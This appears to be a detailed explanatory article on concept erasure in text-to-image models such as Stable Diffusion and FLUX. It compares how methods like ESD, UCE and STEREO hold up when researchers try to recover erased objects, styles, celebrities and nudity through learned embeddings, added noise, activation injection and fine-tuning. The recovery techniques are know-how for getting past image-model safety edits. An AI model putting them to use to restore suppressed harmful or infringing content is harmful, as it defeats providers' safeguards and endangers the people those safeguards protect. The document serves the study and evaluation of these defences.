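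The evaluation tested the models as released. Black Forest Labs says it could not directly measure how well the safeguards withstand deliberate fine-tuning or LoRAs. It expects the safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power. It offers no experiment to support this.

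## Is an erased concept gone from the model?

Prompt tests, like those Cinder ran on FLUX.2, measure how often a model produces a concept when a user asks for it. An edited model may pass because it can no longer draw a parachute, or because it still can but the word "parachute" now leads to something else. A provider who publishes the weights needs to know which, because in the second case a user only has to find another way to get the same pictures. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Lu and colleagues looked for ways to tell the two cases apart.

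### Avoidance and destruction

The study describes two ways in which erasure could work. With avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept. With destruction, the concept itself becomes unlikely, whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

p(x | "parachute") ∝ p(x) · p("parachute" | x)

The first factor, p(x), is the probability that the model produces picture x without any prompt. The second is the probability that the word "parachute" fits x. Avoidance changes the second factor, while destruction, as Lu and colleagues define it, lowers p(x) for pictures of the concept.

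Suppose that without a prompt a model draws a parachute 1% of the time, a kite 1% of the time and something else 98% of the time. The word "parachute" fits a picture of a parachute with probability 0.9, a kite with probability 0.01 and anything else with probability 0.00001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each kind of picture, then dividing the parachute's product by the sum of all three products, gives a parachute in 98.8% of the pictures made with that prompt.

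An edit that causes avoidance could make the word "parachute" fit every picture equally well. The prompt would then have no effect, and the model would draw a parachute 1% of the time, just as it does without a prompt. An edit that causes destruction could leave the fit alone and cut the share of parachutes without a prompt from 1% to 0.0001%. The prompt would then produce a parachute in only 0.8% of pictures and a kite, the next best fit, in 90%. Target accuracy is about 1% in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two edits. But a different text embedding might still produce parachutes after the first edit, while the second leaves hardly any for an embedding to find.

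UCE and ESD-x seem to steer the model away from a concept without removing it, because they change only the layers through which the text affects the picture. An edit to other layers, such as ESD-u, could steer the model away from the concept and also remove some of it.

Lu and colleagues tested these three methods and four others on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the ten Imagenette objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. RECE repeatedly looks for embeddings that still bring the concept back and edits the cross-attention layers to remove them too. STEREO also aims to withstand deliberate attempts at recovery. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the error on pictures of the concept rises. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the concept and then moves the original weights the other way:

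θ_new = θ − α(θ_concept − θ)

For example, if fine-tuning on parachutes raises a weight from 3 to 3.2, the study's α of 1.75 gives a new weight of 2.65.

### Recovery with a learned embedding

The most effective test overall was textual inversion, which learns a new text embedding from pictures of the concept without changing the edited weights. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier found the erased object with the plain prompt and with the learned embedding, and how often it recognised concepts that nobody had tried to erase.

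| Method | Erased object, plain prompt | Erased object, learned embedding | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

All seven methods seem to work about equally well with the plain prompt, but their results differ with the learned embedding. After UCE, the embedding restored target accuracy to 71.2%, not far below the unedited model's 78%, and returned CLIP similarity to about its original level. ESD-x resisted recovery little better, which fits the idea that both methods mainly cut the link between the word and the picture. After ESD-u, which does not change cross-attention, the embedding recovered the concept about half as often.

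The three methods that resisted attempts to restore the erased concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of pictures after UCE, but in only 52.8% after STEREO. This is a serious drawback for a provider who wants to remove parachutes from a model that people use to draw other things. It also makes the low figures for restored concepts harder to interpret, because a model that has become worse at drawing in general will be worse at drawing parachutes too, with or without a learned embedding.

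After gradient ascent, accuracy on unrelated concepts was still about two-thirds of the unedited model's, but the learned embedding recovered the erased objects in fewer than 1% of pictures. General damage to the model doesn't fully explain this difference, so something specific to those objects had also changed. However, an automatic search for prompts recovered the objects in 6.5% of pictures, so the embedding test alone missed some of what the model could still produce.

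### Does recovery prove that the concept was still there?

The table alone doesn't show that UCE leaves the concept in the model, because the embedding is trained on pictures of parachutes, which supply some information from outside. If textual inversion can produce a particular family's teapot, which was not in the training data, it might also produce a parachute after the model has lost the concept.

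A learned embedding can only steer the model towards shapes that its weights can already produce. The teapot embedding worked because the model could already draw other teapots. To produce a parachute, though, the model need not start from the shapes of parachutes. If it has seen hot-air balloons, kites, ropes and people in harnesses, it may be able to combine them into something that a classifier accepts as a parachute.

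A comparison with a model that never had the concept would settle the question. A developer would train two models in the same way, one with pictures of parachutes and one without, erase parachutes from the first, and then learn an embedding for each from the same parachute pictures. If the model trained without parachutes reached a target accuracy of 30%, the 31.8% for ESD-u would be no evidence that any of the concept had survived the edit, but the 71.2% for UCE would still be evidence. If that model reached only 2%, both figures would suggest that some of the concept had survived.

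The comparison would take a lot of compute for a model like Stable Diffusion, which would have to be trained from scratch twice. Researchers have tried versions that take less. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports that textual inversion worked significantly worse for concepts that were poorly represented in the training data, both in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in two small models of handwritten digits trained from scratch. This supports the view that a successful recovery usually draws on something the model learned before. But the result doesn't rule out partial success, and a model of digits has far fewer parts it could combine into a missing shape than a model trained on billions of photographs.

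The seven edited models also serve as a partial control. The same procedure recovered the concept in 71.2% of pictures from one model and 0.6% from another, so an embedding trained on parachutes doesn't produce them in just any model, and the model must contribute a good deal. It remains unclear how much of that contribution is specific to parachutes, because every model in the comparison had learned to generate them before it was edited. STEREO's low figure is also ambiguous, because its developers built it to resist learned embeddings, and it may have blocked this route particularly well while leaving others open.

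Comparing an edited model with the original doesn't solve the problem either. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that models edited with current methods could still reproduce specific pictures of the erased concept from suitable starting noise, and that many did about as well as the unedited model. But the starting noise for a 512 × 512 picture consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished latent, and the researchers derived it from the same picture they wanted to reproduce. Here too, a comparison with a model that never learned the concept is missing.

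### Finishing a picture and filling a hole

A learned embedding changes the text input, so it mostly tests whether text can still make the model draw the concept. Lu and colleagues also tested the edited models with the original prompt and part of a picture instead of a learned embedding.

In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest. In the inpainting test, the edited model filled in a square missing from the middle of a picture of the erased concept. The first three columns give the classifier's accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the CLIP similarity of the filled square alone.

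| Method | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Inpainting, whole picture | Inpainting, CLIP score of the filled part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 77.7 | 29.5 |
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 | 69.1 | 26.8 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 | 63.8 | 22.7 |
| Task vector | 2.4 | 6.1 | 66.8 | 25.9 |
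| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 | 61.7 | 24.8 |

Even STEREO, which never produced the concept from a plain prompt, scores 63.8% on inpainting. The inpainting accuracies are hard to interpret, though, without the classifier's accuracy on the same pictures with the missing square left grey. The classifier was given the whole picture, and the square covered only 225 × 225 of its 512 × 512 pixels, or 19%. The other 81% came from the picture the model had been given, so the classifier may well recognise a church with a hole in the middle.

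The CLIP scores are more useful here because they cover only the part that the edited model drew. For UCE and ESD-x they are fairly close to the unedited model's 29.5, and for STEREO and ESD-u they are much lower. The task-vector model resisted the learned embedding almost as well as any, but its filled squares scored 25.9, and Lu and colleagues describe the results as recognisable. Testing it only with text would have made the erasure look more effective than it was.

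The completion test has no leftover pixels to mislead the classifier, but the first ten steps already fix much of the layout, so some of what the classifier recognises at the end comes from the original model. STEREO's score rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the edited model took over five steps later. An edited model that could only sharpen the image it received would also score higher the later it took over.

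However, a rough layout was not enough for every model. After gradient ascent, only 3.2% of the pictures contained the concept, even with ten steps by the original model. UCE's 62.1% must therefore depend partly on UCE's own weights. I would conclude only that these weights can still develop a faint parachute into a clear one. A model that had never seen a parachute might manage some of this using what it had learned from other round, billowing things.

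### More noise, the same prompt

One test uses only the plain prompt, without a picture or a trained embedding, and varies how much noise the sampler adds at each step. The usual sampler adds no randomness after the start, and it almost never produced an erased concept. Samplers that add an ordinary amount of noise raised target accuracy to about 13% for ESD-u, 17 to 18% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. When Lu and colleagues added more noise than usual, accuracy rose to 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x.

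This is better evidence than a recovery with a learned embedding, because whatever appears in the picture has to come from the edited weights, the word and chance. The frequencies are harder to interpret. For the test with extra noise, the group generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity. If a model drew a parachute in only 1% of pictures, and CLIP always spotted it, a choice from 24 would contain one in

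1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21%

of cases. The test can therefore show that a model is still able to draw the concept, but it exaggerates how often a user would see it. The CLIP scores have a further flaw. They rose to more than 30 for UCE and ESD-x, about the level of the unedited model, but CLIP had also chosen the pictures.

A later study, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), supports this caution. It used a version of the noise test that allowed only one picture per prompt. The erased concept appeared in 4% of pictures on average, and in 9% when the concept was an everyday object.

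Lu and colleagues also compared what the models generated in place of the erased concept as the erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures changed gradually towards a neighbouring concept, like the kite in the example. With the two ESD variants, they changed abruptly and became more varied, much like pictures generated without a prompt. This comparison needs no outside pictures of the concept, and its results match those of the other tests on which methods avoid the concept and which destroy it. However, it relies largely on how the pictures look, and two edits that work differently could produce similar substitutes.

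Lu and colleagues conclude from these results that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x, whose erasure fails when the model is given a learned embedding, a half-finished picture or only extra noise. The evidence is weaker for STEREO, which behaves like destruction in some tests and like avoidance in others. Lu and colleagues also say that the division between the two is not absolute.

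### An audit of the activations

Shi, Wei and colleagues examined the network's internal activations, using sparse autoencoders to split them into features, as OrthoEraser does. They studied six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and MACE. Their 13 concepts were four everyday objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

The group wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. For each feature, they measured how much more strongly it responded to the cat than to the dog, first in the original model and then in the edited one. If the difference is 2.0 before the edit and 0.5 afterwards, a quarter of the response has survived. Then, while the edited model generated a picture, they added the original model's values for a few dozen weakened features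 to its activations. They left the weights and prompts unchanged and tested on different scenes from those used to find the features. As a control, they added the same values to other features chosen at random.

Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 were suitable for the test. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random features and gave significantly higher scores. By this standard, concepts recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted subjects.

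After UCE, for instance, the detector found a fire hydrant in 92% of pictures, compared with 4% for the random features. After ESD-u, the figures were 18% and 0%. Learned embeddings also restored the concept more easily after UCE than after ESD-u. But the bicycle came back in every test picture after either method, so an edit outside cross-attention does not reliably prevent a concept from returning.

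The total of 40 is generous because the group tried two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene and counted a success under either. One rule alone gave 22 recoveries and the other gave 37. The researchers had also seen some of the test results before they settled on the final procedure, so they call this part of the work exploratory.

They therefore fixed the procedure and ran a new test on one combination, a cat erased with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, and in none of 48 with the random features. A 7-to-0 split would rarely happen by chance if the intervention made no difference, but 7 in 48 is 15%, which is well below the 76% in the exploratory results and also under the group's own threshold of 20 points. Three people judged a separate sample and found that 10 of 20 pictures showed a cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with one of 20 for the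 control.

Detectors can also count flawed pictures as successes. Some pictures counted as positive showed cat fur but no cat, and in some of the bicycle pictures repeated frames had crowded out the person in the prompt. Of the 40 recovered combinations, 31 also passed a check that the rest of the scene had stayed roughly the same.

The audit's results agree with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model can stop producing a concept on request and still produce it under other conditions. They don't show how much of the concept remained after the edit, because the added values come from the original model and contain information about cats. Adding these values could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may have assembled its cats from the added information. The control with random features rules out the possibility that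 any disturbance of the same kind would have the same effect, and features from a different concept also had little effect. Neither control shows what the original model's cat values would do in a model that had never learned to draw cats.

The poor results for styles don't show that the styles were gone, because a failed recovery rules out only the method used. A simpler intervention, which added the average difference in activations without selecting features, worked better on the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner.

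Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Shi and colleagues ran one small trial on FLUX.1 [schnell], a newer transformer, after using a different method to erase the English springer from it. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and in 8 of 48 with the random ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

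## How does fine-tuning bring an erased concept back?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, or adds a LoRA to them, and afterwards the ordinary prompt may produce the erased concept again. A learned embedding or a half-finished picture, by contrast, brings the concept back only while someone feeds that input into the model. People may use fine-tuning to restore a concept deliberately, or the concept may return by accident, which is called resurgence.

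### Teaching a model Van Gogh again

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CeFlune, an erasure method that compares how each layer responds to a prompt naming the concept and to an empty prompt, then retrains only the layers that respond differently. To erase the concept of a parachute from Stable Diffusion 1.4, CeFlune changed six layers with 11 million weights, while ESD changed 816 million weights.

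The group also tested how well erasures survive deliberate relearning. They took six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, erased Van Gogh's style from each with a different method, and trained a LoRA for each copy on pictures in that style. The edited weights themselves stayed fixed. The measure was the erasure rate (ER):

ER = 1 − share of pictures in which a detector finds the concept

If the detector finds the style in 2 of 200 pictures, ER is 99%. ER is the reverse of target accuracy and needs a baseline for the same reason. The unedited model has an ER of 0% for Van Gogh but 23.5% for parachutes, because the detector finds no parachute in almost a quarter of its pictures.

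CeFlune's ER for Van Gogh fell from 99% to 6.5% halfway through training and to 0% by the end. The ER of AdvUnlearn, which trains a model to withstand prompts designed to recover the concept, fell only from 92% to 72.5%. ER ended between 1.5% and 18.5% for the other four methods: ESD, UCE, SPM (which adds small trained modules to the model) and ConceptPrune (which removes weights linked to the concept).

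These four methods started from very different ERs. ESD began at 90%, and relearning lowered it by at least 71.5 points. UCE began at 43.5%, so the detector still found Van Gogh in more than half of its pictures before any relearning. SPM began at 53.5% and ConceptPrune at 74.5%. A low final ER for UCE or SPM is therefore partly the result of weak erasure. The detector's criterion was also loose, since it counted a picture as a Van Gogh if he was among its ten most likely artists.

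CeFlune's collapse is surprising because the method had done well against attacks that don't change the weights. Li and colleagues tried five such attacks on nine edited models, using six concepts. On average, the attacks succeeded in 23.7% of attempts against CeFlune, the lowest rate, compared with 30.1% against AdvUnlearn and 61.4% against UCE. Resistance to unusual inputs is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to training, so a provider has to test the two separately.

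As with learned embeddings, the training pictures supplied the style, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the style the six models had kept. Li and colleagues even see the quick return as an advantage, since a provider may want to restore a concept that no longer has to be erased.

Aladawi and colleagues found that the amount of fine-tuning data needed to bring back an erased concept varies widely. A golf ball erased with ESD-u, the variant that edits the layers outside cross-attention, came back after fine-tuning on only 50 pictures. ESD-x, which edits only cross-attention, was about four times as robust. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed, so it can reverse the edit directly, whereas undoing ESD-x requires rebuilding a precise link between a word and a picture. They also found that a style took longer to return than an object, and suggest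 that a style is spread over more of the network.

ESD-x was the weaker of the two variants against learned embeddings, the reverse of the fine-tuning result, so neither variant is more thorough overall. An embedding can bypass the original word, whereas fine-tuning has to reconnect the concept to it.

### Faces that return uninvited

The training pictures in these relearning tests showed the erased concept, but Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures that did not. Besides the test with automobiles, ships and birds, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the edited models on pictures of ten other celebrities. They then prompted the models with the names of the erased people and ran face recognition on the resulting images.

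They compared seven erasure methods. SDD resembles ESD but trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to an empty prompt. SalUn and SHS look for the weights that matter most for the concept and retrain them. EraseDiff also fine-tunes the model, but treats forgetting the concept and keeping the rest as two linked optimisation problems.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the program recognised the erased celebrities. The last column compares the increase after fine-tuning with the drop caused by erasure. That drop is calculated from the 96.5% that Lu, Wang and colleagues measured for the unedited model in their MACE study. The list of celebrities and the prompts also come from that study. For ESD, erasure had removed 96.5 − 14.4 = 82.1 points, and fine-tuning restored 80.6 of them.

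| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the erasure undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 72 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 38 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 92 |
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 98 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 96 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 100 |

EraseDiff is the clearest case of resurgence. The program recognised none of the erased people before fine-tuning and more than two-thirds of them afterwards. SDD reached the highest final value, 96.5%, but more than half of that was already there before fine-tuning because SDD had never removed the celebrities properly. Anyone who saw only the final figure would blame the fine-tuning for a failure of the erasure. SalUn's 36.3% is a milder case of the same problem.

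This result is also better evidence that erased concepts stay in the weights than a learned embedding is. Pictures of ten celebrities contain no information about the faces of a hundred others, and a model is very unlikely to produce a recognisable likeness of a particular actor by chance, so the faces must have come from the edited weights. The argument is weaker for objects, because a model might assemble them from other things it can draw.

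The results varied with the concept as well as the method. In the object test, EraseDiff rose from 0.2% to 99.5% and SDD from 0.0% to 35.5%, while MACE stayed low, at 4.5% before fine-tuning and 3.3% after. SalUn began at 83.1%, so it had hardly erased the concept in the first place. For the film character Iron Man, EraseDiff rose from 0% to 36.7%, UCE remained at 0%, and ESD, SDD and SalUn reached 10%. These values are uncertain by several points because the number of pictures was small.

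The fourth task was to suppress violence, hate, harassment and self-harm. A classifier still flagged 64.9% of UCE's pictures as inappropriate after erasure and 67.0% after fine-tuning. The small rise doesn't make UCE robust here, because the erasure had failed to suppress most of the content. The share of flagged pictures rose from 54.7% to 84.0% for ESD and from 31.7% to 87.6% for EraseDiff.

Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated part of the study on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three of the methods. For the celebrities, the figure rose from 29.1% to 92.9% with ESD, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE. SDD's starting figure of 80.4% was again too high to be informative. The pattern therefore isn't limited to version 1.4, although version 2.1 has a very similar design.

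Resurgence also began early. In a test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, the program recognised 12% of the erased faces after a small fraction of the usual training. Resurgence increased sharply with the number of concepts erased at once when ESD was used, but the number made no clear difference for the other six methods.

After fine-tuning, an erased object sometimes appeared in pictures whose prompts didn't mention it. For example, a model from which MACE had removed automobiles produced one for the prompt "a photo of an airplane". The group calls this incidental resurgence and considers it more worrying than ordinary resurgence, since a user can't avoid it by choosing harmless prompts. However, it was rare. In a test with 2,000 prompts about other objects, the highest rate for any method was 0.8%, or about 15 prompts, and three of the seven methods had no cases.

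### Why UCE held

The model edited with UCE barely changed in these tests, even though its fine-tuning was more thorough. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained most of the edited models with LoRA. When LoRA brought nothing back in the UCE model, they trained all its weights, and the program still recognised only 0.4% of the erased celebrities.

They suggest two reasons. The first is that UCE uses a formula to connect the name directly to a more general idea, such as "a person", and the second is that it changes only the cross-attention layers. The second reason can't be sufficient, because most of their ESD models had also been edited in cross-attention, and those recovered the erased concepts almost completely. How a method edits these layers must matter too.

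The miniature UCE edit helps explain the difference. With "parachute" as (1, 0) and "sky" as (0, 1), it changed the matrix from (5, 1) to (1, 1), so the output for "parachute" fell from 5 to 1. When the model trains on a picture, the gradient changes this matrix in proportion to the caption's embedding. Pictures captioned "sky" therefore change only the second number, perhaps to (1, 1.3). The first number, which the edit lowered, stays at 1, so "parachute" remains erased.

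Captions about kites, with the embedding (0.5, 1), do change the first weight. If training adds 0.4 times this embedding, the matrix becomes (1.2, 1.4), and the output for "parachute" rises slightly, to 1.2. To bring that output back to 5 with kite captions alone, training would have to add (4, 8), which would raise the output for "sky" to 9 and ruin it. Captions that contain the word "parachute" can restore the first weight without this damage. This fits both experiments, since UCE's erasure lasted through training on other people's faces but not through training on pictures in Van Gogh's style.

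A learned embedding can easily get around the same edit. The edited matrix gives the embedding (1, 4) an output of 5, which used to mean a parachute. Training on unrelated pictures doesn't reward the model for reconnecting the word "parachute" to that output, but a learned embedding can produce it without the word.

ESD changes the model's weights over many training steps, and the effects spread beyond the erased name. When Lu, Wang and colleagues prompted ESD models for an erased celebrity, they often got a picture without any face. If ESD had weakened the link between names and faces in general, fine-tuning on ten other celebrities could repair that link for everyone, including the hundred erased celebrities. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

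### Cartoons that undo an erasure

Pictures of other celebrities still have something in common with pictures of the erased people, because both are portraits with names. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used less closely related images. They removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the edited models on three sets of drawings, including Pokémon and characters from the series *Naruto*. They checked that the pictures and captions were harmless.

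One test used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style, then prompted the model with the titles of ten of his best-known paintings. The CLIP similarity between picture and prompt was 31.3 for the unedited model and 17.3 after the erasure. Fine-tuning on the drawings raised it to between 20.7 and 25.3, depending on the set. The average was 22.4, which is a recovery of a little over a third of the loss.

The score may understate how fully the style returned, because the new pictures showed Van Gogh's style in a simplified, cartoon form, which matches a painting's title less well. As a control, the group fine-tuned the unedited model on the same drawings. Its score hardly changed, from 31.3 to an average of 31.4, so the drawings didn't raise the score by themselves.

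Kim and colleagues report the same effect for nudity. A detector flagged 11.5% of pictures after erasure with ESD and an average of 27.4% after the fine-tuning. With SDD, the share rose from 4.3% to 24.8%. For the unedited model, it fell from 56.5% to 50.8%, so the drawings hadn't taught the models anything explicit. The detector makes mistakes, for instance with balls and fruit, but these would affect the figures both before and after fine-tuning. The effect was strongest with the set of drawings closest to the erased content.

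Unsafe pictures became more common early in the training, while the cartoon style took longer to appear. Kim and colleagues conclude that the weights first move back towards the original model and only then adapt to the new material. Suppose, for example, that one weight was originally 3, which suited pictures of all kinds, and the erasure lowered it to 2. If the best value for cartoons is 3.1, training on cartoons raises the weight by 1.1. The first 1.0 of that increase undoes the erasure, and the remaining 0.1 adapts the weight to cartoons.

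The group tested this account by building the erasure as a separate LoRA, taking it off before fine-tuning, and putting it back afterwards. In the example, training now starts from 3 and adds only 0.1, and the restored erasure brings the weight down to 2.1. With this procedure, the average CLIP similarity for Van Gogh stayed low, at 16.5, but it rose to 19.9 when the erasure LoRA stayed on during training. The average share of pictures flagged for nudity was 6.1% instead of 17.1% for ESD, and 1.8% instead of 29.1% for SDD.

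The result supports the idea that the training was cancelling the edit, because the drawings were the same and the only difference was whether the edit was present during training. The procedure offers limited protection because it relies on a cooperative user and would require the provider of an open-weight model to publish the erasure as a removable part.

The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. When the group had applied ESD to the whole denoiser, training a LoRA on the Pokémon pictures barely changed the share of unsafe pictures, from 9.2% to 8.9%, but training the whole denoiser raised it to 13.6%. When the erasure was itself a LoRA, training a second LoRA raised the share from 3.9% to 20.0%. A provider that tests only one of these combinations could draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

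### Eleven methods and a doubtful score

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, used eleven methods to suppress harmful content in Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the edited models on a wider range of material: everyday photographs, artistic and medical pictures, and photographs with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi. They used two automatic classifiers to count harmful pictures before and after fine-tuning. On 250 pictures that people had also judged, the classifiers wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones and missed 11% of the harmful ones.

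Fine-tuning improved picture quality for every method. AdvUnlearn's FID, for example, fell by 57 points, while its robustness score was among the worst. A user who compared pictures from before and after fine-tuning would therefore see an improvement and have no reason to suspect that the safeguards had weakened.

The robustness score, R, is supposed to capture that weakening. According to the paper, it is

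R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the rise in harmfulness. If nothing changes, Δ is 0 and R is 0.5. A lower score means more harmful pictures and a higher one means fewer. The paper expresses harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, so the lowest score in the test with everyday photographs, 0.149 for a method called FMN, would correspond to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points.

However, the published scores can't all come from this formula. SalUn's safety score implies that only 0.2% of its pictures were harmful before the fine-tuning. Even if that share fell to zero, R could be no higher than 0.55, yet one of SalUn's published scores is 1.000. Alam and colleagues may have used another formula in which 1 means no change. In that case, most of the methods became less safe, though R alone isn't enough to work out by how much. The scores can still be used to rank the methods, and a score below 0.5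 means a method became less safe under either formula.

RECE, which extends UCE, scored highest on everyday photographs at 0.980, followed by UCE at 0.942, ESD at 0.684, STEREO at 0.383, AdvUnlearn at 0.159 and FMN at 0.149. Most methods scored lower with captions in other languages, with ESD falling to 0.291 and UCE to 0.571. UCE's high score on photographs is consistent with the celebrity test. AdvUnlearn's low score is harder to reconcile with its resistance to relearning Van Gogh, but that test concerned a painter's style, while this one concerned harmful content in general.

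### Tests on newer models

Alam and colleagues also ran some of the methods on SDXL and on Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer. The table gives the robustness scores.

| Method and model | Everyday photographs | Captions in other languages | Artistic and medical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| ESD, SDXL | 0.603 | 0.321 | 0.687 |
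| ESD, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.559 | 0.300 | 0.640 |
| UCE, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| UCE, SDXL | 0.861 | 0.601 | 0.871 |
| UCE, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.850 | 0.620 | 0.860 |

The two methods rank in the same order on all three models, and ESD scores around 0.3 on each with captions in other languages. Using a transformer doesn't seem to prevent later training from undoing an erasure.

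UCE may have scored highly on Stable Diffusion 3 because it erased little to begin with. When Li and colleagues adapted UCE to that model, the average ER for six concepts was 35.1%, compared with 31.4% for the unedited model, and the ER for parachutes rose only from 12.5% to 25.5%. If the version in the other study was similarly weak, fine-tuning had little to undo. ESD reached an average ER of 95.8%, but it made pictures for ordinary captions much worse.

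Kim and colleagues fine-tuned another transformer, FLUX.1 [dev], on the Pokémon pictures. When prompted for an artist's signature, the model included one in 3% of its pictures before the training and 25% afterwards, although the Pokémon pictures contained no signatures. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning reactivates something the developers had suppressed.

Black Forest Labs may have erased signatures from FLUX.1, but it hasn't documented doing so. It may instead have trained the model towards clean, attractive pictures, which rarely have signatures. The fine-tuning also moved the model towards drawings, which have signatures more often than photographs do. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can bring out something that the new training pictures don't contain, but nobody outside the company knows whether it reversed an erasure.

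### What the linear theory proves

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of resurgence. They replace the denoiser with a single matrix W, which predicts the noise as W·x_t, where

x_t = √α · x_0 + √(1 − α) · ε

As before, x_0 is the clean picture, ε is the noise and α is the signal share. The loss is the average of ‖W·x_t − ε‖². The erased concept occupies a subspace C of the space of pictures, and the matrix P_C keeps only the part of a vector that lies in C. Successful erasure means P_C·W = 0, so the model no longer produces any output in C.

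The group argues that fine-tuning pushes the weights back into C whenever the directions of its gradients, S, overlap with C. They call the amount of overlap γ and derive a lower limit for the part of the gradient that lies in C:

‖P_C·∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1 − α) · √γ

From this they conclude that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable. But the gradient can be worked out exactly, and overlap plays no part in it. Differentiating the loss gives

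∇L = 2 · (W·Σ_t − √(1 − α) · I)

Here I is the identity matrix, and Σ_t = α·Σ + (1 − α)·I describes how much the noisy pictures vary in each direction, with Σ doing the same for the clean ones. The second term comes from the average of ε·x_tᵀ. The noise is independent of the picture, so only the noise inside x_t contributes to this average. Applying P_C removes the first term, because P_C·W is zero, and leaves

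P_C·∇L = −2√(1 − α) · P_C

The result is the same for any new pictures, including portraits, Pokémon and photographs of parachutes. As long as there is noise to predict, the weights in C must change, even if the pictures have nothing in common with the erased concept.

The overlap γ is zero in every realistic case, so the formula shows only that the gradient is at least zero. The paper defines γ as the smallest eigenvalue of P_S·P_C·P_S, which is the smallest factor by which this matrix stretches any direction. P_S reduces every direction perpendicular to S to zero, so γ is zero unless S is the whole space. Even then, P_C reduces every direction perpendicular to C to zero, so γ is above zero only if the concept also fills the entire space of pictures.

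A more generous definition of γ, which uses only directions inside S, doesn't fix the argument. Suppose pictures have two dimensions, C is the horizontal axis and S is a single diagonal line. Then γ is 0.5 instead of 0, and with α = 0.5 the limit on the gradient in C is 1, while the exact value is 1.41. If a more varied set of pictures adds a second direction to S, then S also includes the vertical axis, which has no overlap with C, so γ drops to 0 although the gradient in C is still 1.41. One lemma in the proof also fails under this definition.

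That the weights move doesn't mean that the concept returns. This is easiest to see with one direction and one weight, w. The loss is lowest when

w = √(1 − α) / (α·σ² + 1 − α)

where σ² is the variance of the new pictures in the concept's direction. With α = 0.5, the numerator is 0.707. If the variance is 1, the denominator is 1 and the best weight is 0.71. If the variance is only 0.1, the denominator is 0.55 and the best weight is 1.29.

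Both cases start from w = 0 with the same gradient, −1.41, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step takes the weight to 0.14 in either case. After that they slowly diverge. To see what the weights mean for the picture, take a noisy value of 1 and calculate the clean value that the model would infer from it, using (1 − 0.707·w) / 0.707:

| Situation | Weight | Inferred clean value |
|---|---|---|
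| Immediately after the erasure | 0 | 1.41 |
| New pictures with variance 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| New pictures with variance 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.13 |

Suppose the original training pictures had a variance of 1 in this direction, so the original weight was 0.71. New pictures with the same variance restore this weight exactly, and the model treats the direction as it did before the erasure. If their variance is 0.1 instead, the weight moves almost twice as far, but the model treats nearly everything in this direction as noise and removes it. The concept becomes fainter than it was in the original model, even though the weight changed more.

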